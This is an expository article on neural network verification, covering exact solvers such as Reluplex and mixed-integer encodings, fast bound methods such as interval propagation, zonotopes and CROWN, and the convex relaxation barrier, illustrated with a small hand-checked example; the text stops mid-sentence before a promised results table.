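# Complete and incomplete neural network verifiers, and why some networks can be certified and others cannot

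## What a verifier is asked to prove

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property stated mathematically, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a given set, which is usually infinite. In the most common case, the network classifies images, the set contains every picture that differs from a given picture by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property is that the label stays the same. Engineers want such proofs because networks now do work in which a wrong output can do harm, and because a change too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's label. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

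A complete verifier searches until it finds either a proof or an input that breaks the property, however long that takes. An incomplete verifier computes a fast, deliberately pessimistic estimate of what the network can output, and returns "unknown" when the estimate is too pessimistic to settle the question. How often that happens depends on the network's weights, the numbers set during training, and training can be designed to make it happen less often.

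There are too many possible inputs to test one by one. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2^784 images. Testing a sample, however large, leaves the rest unexamined. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

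A verifier is asked to prove narrow properties that people can write down, such as stability under small changes to the input, or the same loan decision for two applicants who differ only in gender. Nobody can write down the broader property that a classifier labels every picture correctly. Bollig remarks in his lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), that a precise definition of which pictures show a dog would probably make the network unnecessary. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) counts himself among those who think that choosing which properties to verify is harder than verifying them.

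### Networks and properties

A ReLU network, the kind that most of this research deals with, alternates two operations. An affine map multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases: z = Wx + b. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns a negative number into zero and leaves any other number alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the last layer usually has no ReLUs. With a single layer of ReLUs (a "hidden" layer) the whole network is

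f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2.

A classifier outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Each ReLU has two modes, passing its input on or outputting zero. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single affine map, which is easy to analyse. Verification is difficult because there are so many combinations of modes.

A property consists of an input set X and an output set Y, and it holds for a network f if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) puts every method it surveys into this form. Albarghouthi's textbook gives an example from an aircraft collision avoidance system, in which the network scores each possible manoeuvre and the system takes the one with the lowest score. If the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than one's own, the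 score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

Most of the literature is about local robustness. Given an input x0 with correct label y and a number ε, the input set is the box of all inputs in which each coordinate is within ε of the corresponding coordinate of x0. The network is locally robust at x0 if it predicts y everywhere in that box. For each other class, the margin is the score of y minus the score of that class. Robustness means that the smallest margin, over all other classes and all inputs in the box, is greater than zero.

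Verification therefore becomes a minimisation problem. Bunel and colleagues show that this covers far more than robustness. For any property built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or", adding a few layers to the end of the network gives it a single output, and the sign of that output's minimum determines whether the property holds. A verifier needs only the sign, but a positive minimum also gives the margin by which the property holds.

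### An example small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The correct class has the constant score 2.5. The only other class has the score h1 + h2, so the margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2. The running example of Singh and colleagues begins with the same hidden layer. In local robustness terms, x0 is the point (0, 0) and ε is 1. At x0 both hidden units are zero and the margin is 2.5, so the network classifies the centre of the square correctly. The verifier must determine whether the margin stays positive on the rest of the square.

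Each unit is either on or off, which leaves four cases.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 + h2 | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2·x1 | 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The sum h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 all along the edge x1 = 1. The true minimum margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the property holds. For a box of radius ε, the same four cases give a minimum margin of 2.5 − 2ε, so this network is robust at the origin for every ε below 1.25.

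Hidden unit h1 reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 at the corner (1, −1), but they cannot both reach 2 at the same input. While both are active, increasing x2 raises h1 by exactly as much as it lowers h2, and the proof depends on tracking this relationship.

There were four cases because the input of each unit runs from −2 to 2 over the square, so each unit can be on or off. Such units are called unstable. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole input set. As *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) describes, a verifier can replace a stable ReLU with the identity if it is always on, or with zero if it is always off. If we shrink the square to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, both units are stable. The margin is then 2.5 − 2·x1, which has a minimum of 0.5 at x1 = 1.

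In practice, a verifier uses computed bounds on a unit's input because the exact range is unknown. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore defines a unit as active if its lower bound is above zero, inactive if its upper bound is zero or less, and unstable otherwise. If the bounds are loose, a unit that is always active or always inactive can still count as unstable, which adds to the verifier's work. An exact method that handles the active and inactive cases separately may have to check up to 2^U combinations for U unstable units, so *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) treats each unit it can stabilise as halving the worst-case search. The number of unstable units can therefore matter more than the size of the network. According to the 2018 paper on ReLU stability, a model with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 are unstable is likely to be much easier to verify than one with 200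 that are all unstable.

### Proved, violated or unknown

A verifier can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample (an input in the set for which the output condition fails), or return "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes these answers as 1, −1 and 0.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. In the yearly competition for these programs, each problem consists of a property, a network and a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time gives no more information than an incomplete one that stops without an answer. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that hard properties often cannot be verified with a reasonable amount of computation.

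An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum margin by replacing the exact set of values that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set. If the bound is positive, the true minimum is also positive, and the proof is finished. If the bound is negative, the true minimum could still be positive or negative, so the verifier answers "unknown". For the example network, 0.1 and −0.3 are both correct lower bounds on the true minimum of 0.5, but only 0.1 proves that the minimum is positive. The first exact solvers, from 2017, avoid this problem by working through the modes of the ReLUs, which takes more time.

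The answers also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once on that input. A bare "proved" offers no comparable test, so a user has to trust the verifier. The competition's scoring, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reflects this difference. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample that works.

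### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Looking for counterexamples takes less computation with an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the box, moves step by step in a direction that lowers the margin, and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the box. If it reaches a negative margin, the property is false, but if it doesn't, a counterexample may still exist elsewhere in the box. Bunel and colleagues stress that a verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, which is stronger than showing that a search found none.

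An attack can miss a counterexample that exists. If the small network's constant is lowered from 2.5 to 1.9, the property becomes false, because at (1, 0) both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is −0.1. But in the quarter of the square where x1 is below −|x2|, both units are off, so the margin is 1.9 everywhere and its gradient is zero. A gradient attack that starts there never moves. A few restarts solve the problem in two dimensions, but no feasible number of restarts covers the box in 784 dimensions.

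*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows with trained networks that the failure of strong attacks does not prove a network robust. The team trained 26 small networks, with at most 75 input numbers each, and planted ten counterexamples in every network while training it to resist attack everywhere else. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly, in boxes reaching 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction, so the misclassified regions are very thin. Because the team planted these counterexamples on purpose, the result is little evidence of how common they are in ordinary networks.

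The same benchmark revealed false proofs from three verifiers. Two of the leading programs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported planted cases in two of the networks as proved. Both relied on a shared library that wrongly assumed the window in sliding-window averaging layers always moves by its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, also gave false proofs, for reasons its developers could only guess at. All three methods are sound on paper, but a bug in the implementation can still produce a false proof.

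Solvers often treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results as it computes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that this mismatch can make a guarantee fail once the network is in use.

### Certified accuracy

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. To rate a whole network, researchers report its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a named verifier proves robust within a stated time limit. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a better verifier or a longer time limit can raise it even if the network's weights stay the same.

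The true share of inputs on which a network is robust is normally unknown, but it can be bounded. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that the share proved robust is a lower bound and the share that survives attack is an upper bound. Suppose a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images, an attack succeeds on 200 of those, and a verifier proves 550 robust. The true share is then between 55% and 70%. The other 150 correctly classified images are unresolved because either the attack was too weak to break them or the verifier was too weak to prove them robust.

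### Proof and understanding

None of these definitions refers to what happens inside the network. Albarghouthi says explicitly that the properties specify how outputs depend on inputs, but not how the network computes its outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the language in which researchers write verification problems. It follows the principle that a query should constrain the function a network computes rather than the details of the model file, although queries can refer to hidden layers. Liu and colleagues exclude from their survey methods that try to turn a network's parameters into a description of its function.

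Bollig gives two example networks, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a reader can work out by hand that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, which suggests something close to a maximum, but Bollig says only that it is less clear what the network computes. A verifier would apply the same procedure to both networks.

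The proof for the small example was of this mechanical sort, going through four cases without considering what h1 and h2 compute. A shorter proof uses the fact that |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is always twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Since h1 + h2 is at most that sum, it is at most 2. Finding this proof depends on seeing what the hidden units compute. It saves little work with two units, but with thousands of unstable units the case-by-case proof may never finish. A verifier reads every weight in the network, but does verification also require an understanding of how the network works?

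## 2017 to 2019: exact solvers that know nothing about the network

The exact solvers that appeared in 2017 treat a network as a list of arithmetic constraints. To check a property, a solver adds the property's negation to the list and looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution contains a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver can show that no solution exists. For the small example network, the solver checks whether any x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 make h1 + h2 at least 2.5. It needs no information about the roles of h1 and h2 in the network.

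Without the ReLUs this would be routine, because everything else in the list is a linear equation or inequality. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can handle very large systems of them. A solver could run simplex on every combination of ReLU modes, but there are usually far too many combinations to check.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this splitting by extending the simplex method. Its name is short for "ReLU with simplex". Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. Each step moves one variable back into range and adjusts others to keep the equations true, which may push another variable out of range. The method stops when every variable is in range, or when one is out of range and no permitted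 change to the others would bring it closer.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function. If the input is 0 and the output is 0.5, for example, the solver repairs the violation by changing one value to match the other. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and their sum as its output. They ask whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1.

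1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is below its range, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so the first of these rises to 0.5 as well.
3. The first ReLU is now broken, since its input is still 0. The solver raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input equals −x and becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

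All the constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The solver never had to consider the modes of either ReLU.

Repairs can also repeat indefinitely, so Reluplex counts them. After five repairs to the same ReLU, a threshold the team chose by experiment, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The team proved that the method is sound and complete, and that it always terminates when applied this way.

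A proof usually requires some splitting, because the solver has to rule out every input. In the small example, suppose the solver splits on h1 first. If h1 is off, the sum h1 + h2 is just h2, which is at most 2. If h1 is on, the sum is x1 + x2 + h2. The solver has not yet fixed how h2 depends on its input, so it cannot rule out 2.5 and has to split again. If h2 is off, the sum is x1 + x2, which is at most 2. If h2 is on, x2 cancels and the sum is 2·x1, which is also at most 2. The proof takes three cases, one fewer than the table in the previous section.

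After each split, Reluplex recomputes the ranges of other variables, and a narrower range can determine another ReLU's mode without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined the modes of the rest.

### Two days for one proof

The team tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. Engineers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters.

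The property from Albarghouthi's textbook about a distant, slow intruder is the first of ten that the team tried. These six show the range of outcomes:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
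| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | not given |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The 50-hour proof took 548,496 splits, far fewer than the 2^300 combinations of modes that 300 ReLUs could have in principle. The solver never had more than 50 nested splits open at once.

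People who knew the system had to interpret the violations that Reluplex found. They accepted the 35 violations in the second row because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the original lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

Solving time also depended heavily on the size of the input set. For one network and test point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds with ε at 0.01 and about four hours with ε at 0.1.

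General-purpose tools did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple questions about two of the networks, each with a four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Two well-known logic solvers answered none, and two others answered two each.

Its successor, Marabou, was faster still. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), it could verify each ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour on four processor cores. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that still splits cases but no longer uses Reluplex's repair procedure by default, and that recomputes bounds layer by layer at every step of its search. It can also write out a certificate for a proof, which a separate program can check. This partly answers the complaint that a bare "proved" has to be taken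 on trust. The certificate lists the case splits and gives, for each final case, a combination of the linear constraints that contradicts the variables' ranges. Researchers are also still adapting the original algorithm, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Why no solver is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues did not expect their method to be fast in every case, because deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A method that did this quickly for all networks could be used to solve every problem in the class NP quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

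The argument turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of c is then 1 − c, and one ReLU computes "a or b or c":

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. A final unit adds up the values of the m clauses. The total reaches m only if every clause is true, so an input that produces m is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that could quickly prove or refute "the total stays below m" would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

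A network's inputs, however, are real numbers, and setting every variable to 1/2 makes every clause come out as 1, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs an extra part that rules out everything except 0 and 1. The one in the Reluplex paper doesn't work, because every input between 0 and 1 passes its test, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Their replacement computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), the distance from x to 1/2, and requires the result to be exactly 1/2, which happens only when x is 0 or 1.

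Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. But it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, since a solver can try every combination of modes and solve a linear problem for each. Only the unstable ReLUs need to stay below this limit, because stable ones are already linear.

Exact verification can be hard even when a network's weights do not line up exactly. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms. The proof uses networks that encode 3-SAT problems, in which the gap between a safe and an unsafe output grows with the number of clauses, so the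 noise almost never changes the right answer. The theorem leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

Having few inputs does not help in general either. The most obvious exact method lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n units per layer, this takes time of the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method can do essentially better on all networks, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. A solver that is fast in practice must therefore benefit from something particular about the networks it is given.

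### The same problem with switches

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, left the search to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input a and output h, and suppose that a is known to lie between l (negative) and u (positive). A switch z, equal to 0 or 1, records the mode:

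h ≥ 0
h ≥ a
h ≤ u·z
h ≤ a − l·(1 − z)

If z = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ a, and since h ≥ a, h must equal a. If z = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, and since h ≥ 0, h must equal 0. In each case the other upper limit on h has no effect. The four lines therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

In the small example, both units have inputs between −2 and 2, so l = −2 and u = 2. The whole verification problem is to minimise 2.5 − h1 − h2, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, z1 and z2 equal to 0 or 1, and

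h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 2·z1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − z1)
h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ 2·z2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2·(1 − z2)

An optimiser typically starts by letting the switches take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. The minimum of this problem is −0.5, reached for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with both switches at 3/4 and both units at 1.5, although the real units output 1 at that point. This bound is too low to prove anything, so the optimiser tries both values of z1. With z1 = 0 the minimum is 0.5, and that branch is finished. With z1 = 1 it is still −0.5, so the optimiser tries both values of z2, each of which gives 0.5. Solving these five linear problems establishes that the true minimum margin is 0.5.

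Wider limits l and u can make the proof longer, even though the encoding stays exact. With limits of −10 and 10, which are also correct for the example, the first linear problem has a minimum of −8.5, setting z1 to 0 no longer finishes that branch, and the proof needs seven linear problems. The extra cases multiply in a network with hundreds of units.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into l and u. They first compute rough limits for each unit with interval arithmetic, which uses only the ranges of the previous layer. If these limits show that the unit is stable, it needs no switch. Otherwise, they solve linear programs to get tighter limits. On one MNIST network, the full method averaged 3.5 seconds per image. The average was 58 seconds when the limits had to hold for all possible images, not just those within ε of the given image. It rose to 4,598 seconds when they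 replaced each pair l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two absolute values.

On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues' method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that flips a label, although the Reluplex times came from another team's experiments. The method used Gurobi, which had performed poorly on ACAS Xu. The tasks and the encodings were both different. Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi one very large constant in place of l and u, which may explain part of its poor performance.

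### Results by training method

Tjeng and colleagues applied their verifier to networks from several training methods, allowing the solver up to 1,200 seconds per image. Some networks were trained on images altered by PGD attacks. Others were trained to minimise an upper bound on their worst-case loss, calculated with either linear programming or semidefinite programming, which is more general. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs. The last column gives the share of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one point in the box. It shows a range where the solver timed out on some images.

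| Training and network | Data, ε | ReLUs | Unstable | Mean time | Error in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound, small convolutional | MNIST, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| PGD attacks, same architecture | MNIST, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Linear bound, large convolutional | MNIST, 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| PGD attacks, two hidden layers | MNIST, 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
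| Semidefinite bound, one hidden layer | MNIST, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| Linear bound, small convolutional | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22.4 s | 49.84–50.20% |
| Linear bound, residual | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 s | 77.29–77.60% |

The 4.38% in the first row was the first exact adversarial error computed for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. Exact results also show how much an attack can miss in networks without planted counterexamples. On a version of the first network trained for ε = 0.4, PGD gave an error of 39.22%, but the true error was 48.98%.

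The first two rows have the same architecture, but the second network took about 39 times as long. Total size explains very little, since the slowest network in the table has 500 ReLUs and one with more than 100,000 took a twentieth of the time. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide, but the residual network has the most and is still quick. One reason is that the bounds alone ruled out about seven of the nine wrong labels per image for that network, and none for the slowest one. The residual network also mislabels 73% of the unaltered test images.

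### Does the solver need insight?

An exact solver's guarantee requires no insight into what the network has learned. The constraints can encode any weights, trained or random, and the soundness proofs apply to all of them. The guarantee does assume exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that using floating-point arithmetic for speed leaves soundness unproven in practice, and Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to robustness results from a complete verifier.

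Running time, however, depends on the weights. The comparison above can't isolate the effect of unstable ReLUs, because the networks differ in other ways. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* provides a cleaner test. It adds the term −tanh(1 + u·l) to the training loss for each ReLU. This term is low when l and u have the same sign, so training pushes units towards being stable. The paper compares two MNIST networks trained identically, except that only one used this term. That network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the other, and the same verifier was 65 times faster on it, but its ordinary accuracy was one percentage point lower.

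A network that is easier to prove robust is not necessarily more robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, adding the same term raised the share of images proved robust within two minutes from 7.09% to 20.27%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and the share of images still classified correctly under a PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the network with the added term was probably less robust.

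Crudely pruning a trained network can make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the slow 500-unit network, set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. They did not need to work out what the deleted weights did. Ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the upper limit on the error in the box dropped from 30.81% to 18.26%.

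So an exact solver does need some numerical information about the network, namely the range of each unit's input over the box. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that when these ranges leave hundreds of units unstable, the bounds from Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, are generally inaccurate. Tighter ranges take longer to compute, so the best method for computing them depends on the time available. In the experiments of *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024), quick, loose methods verified more cases under short time limits, and slow, tight ones overtook them as the limits grew.

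For the quickest MNIST network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier spent 3.44 of its 3.52 seconds per image computing ranges and only 0.08 seconds on the mixed-integer problem. It did not have to branch on any switch for more than 95% of the test images.

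## 2018 to 2019: fast bounds that may answer unknown

From 2018, several groups built verifiers that compute ranges for the units and the margin without the exact solver's search. These incomplete verifiers take seconds or minutes on networks with thousands of ReLUs, whereas Reluplex often needed hours on networks with 300.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) verifies networks using abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs. The verifier starts with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every permitted input. For each layer, it computes a new shape of the same kind that contains everything the layer can output from any point in the old one. The new shape may include extra points that no input reaches, but it never leaves out a reachable one. If every point in the final shape satisfies the property, the verifier has proved it. Otherwise it answers "unknown",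 because the points that violate the property may all be extra ones.

The choice of shape determines how many extra points there are and how long the computation takes.

### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each unit a lower and an upper limit of its own. A verifier can store a box as a vector of centres c and a vector of radii r. An affine layer Wx + b then gives a new box:

centre = Wc + b
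radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed, because in the worst case every input change pushes the output in the same direction. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with zero. This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP), and it takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

In the small example, x1 and x2 have centre 0 and radius 1. The inputs of both hidden units, a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2, therefore have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. The margin 2.5 − h1 − h2 has centre 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 and radius 2, so its lower bound is −1.5. IBP answers "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too low because a box bounds each unit separately, which allows h1 and h2 to both reach 2 at the same input.

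IBP can fail even when no ReLU is unstable. On the smaller rectangle, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, both hidden units are always on and the true minimum margin is again 0.5. But IBP gives each unit a range from 0 to 1.5, so its lower bound on the margin is −0.5.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps links between units by storing each unit as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols, where each symbol ranges from −1 to 1. Units whose formulas share a symbol remain linked. In the example, x1 and x2 can serve as the symbols, and the formulas a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2 are exact. Zonotopes never lose precision at affine layers.

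Unstable ReLUs do, because no formula of this kind can describe their bend. DeepZ, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) present in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. If its input lies between l and u, the lines have slope u/(u − l), and a new symbol e records where the output lies between them. With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives

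h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e1/2
h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + e2/2

Adding these cancels x2 and gives x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which is at most 3. The margin is therefore at least −0.5, which is better than the interval bound but still too low for a proof. The formula also allows h1 + h2 to be as low as −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ achieved 97% verification accuracy on a network with 88,500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. Unlike Reluplex, it also accounts for floating-point rounding in its bounds.

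### Linear bounds and backward substitution

The two lines around a ReLU do not have to be parallel. Both CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in January 2019, choose them separately. For an unstable ReLU with input a and output h,

s·a ≤ h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any s between 0 and 1.

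The upper line joins the ReLU's output at a = l, which is 0, to its output at a = u, which is u. Because the ReLU's graph bends upwards, it never rises above this line between l and u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope s. CROWN sets s to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin. In the example, the upper line is h ≤ a/2 + 1.

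1. The margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2. Both units have negative coefficients, so the margin is lowest when they are large. Replacing each with its upper line gives a lower bound of 0.5 − a1/2 − a2/2.
2. Replacing a1 with x1 + x2 and a2 with x1 − x2 makes x2 cancel, leaving 0.5 − x1.
3. Since x1 is at most 1, the margin is at least −0.5.

If a unit had a positive coefficient, the verifier would use its lower line in the first step. In a deeper network, it repeats the first two steps layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

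Backward substitution inserts numerical ranges only at the end, rather than at every layer as IBP does, so terms such as x2 can cancel first. On the smaller rectangle, where both ReLUs are always on, it gives the expression 2.5 − 2·x1 and the exact minimum of 0.5. Any loss of precision comes from the unstable ReLUs, each of which the method bounds separately.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first run a separate backward pass for every unit in the earlier layers. For a network with m layers of n units, the time grows as m²n³. This is much slower than IBP, but the time does not grow exponentially, as it can in an exact search. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for networks with more than 10,000 units.

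Choosing the lower line separately let CROWN prove robustness to larger perturbations. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, it raised the average provable ε from 0.0082, achieved by an earlier method with parallel lines, to 0.0100. The average time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the provable ε increased by 26%. CROWN also uses tangent lines to handle smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, while the exact solvers of 2017 relied on the two linear pieces of a ReLU. Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to produce the first robustness proofs for images that an attacker may rotate.

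An ε of 0.01 is a change of about two and a half grey levels out of 255. The radius could be this small because the network is fragile or because the bound is loose.

### The convex relaxation barrier

An obvious improvement is to keep both natural lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, instead of choosing one. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph between l and u. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The verifier now has to solve a linear program, and backward substitution gives only a quick estimate of its solution.

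The triangle does not help in the small example. If the switches in Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer encoding can take fractional values, the encoding reduces to the same triangles, so the minimum is again −0.5. At that minimum, both units are at 1.5, while the real units output 1.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers. If a method relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of that ReLU's own input, its bound can be no better than the triangle bound. This family includes AI2, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. It also includes methods that solve the dual problem, in which the verifier assigns a penalty weight to breaking each constraint and searches for the weights that give the highest lower bound. The paper proved that the best dual bound equals the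 triangle bound.

They then measured how much this limit matters in practice. For every hidden unit, they solved two linear programs to find the tightest l and u that the triangles allow, and then solved one more program for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 processor-years. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, as shares of test images. The attack gives a lower limit on the share for which the network misclassifies some point in the box, and the last two columns give upper limits. The exact solver had an hour per image, and a range means that it did not always finish.

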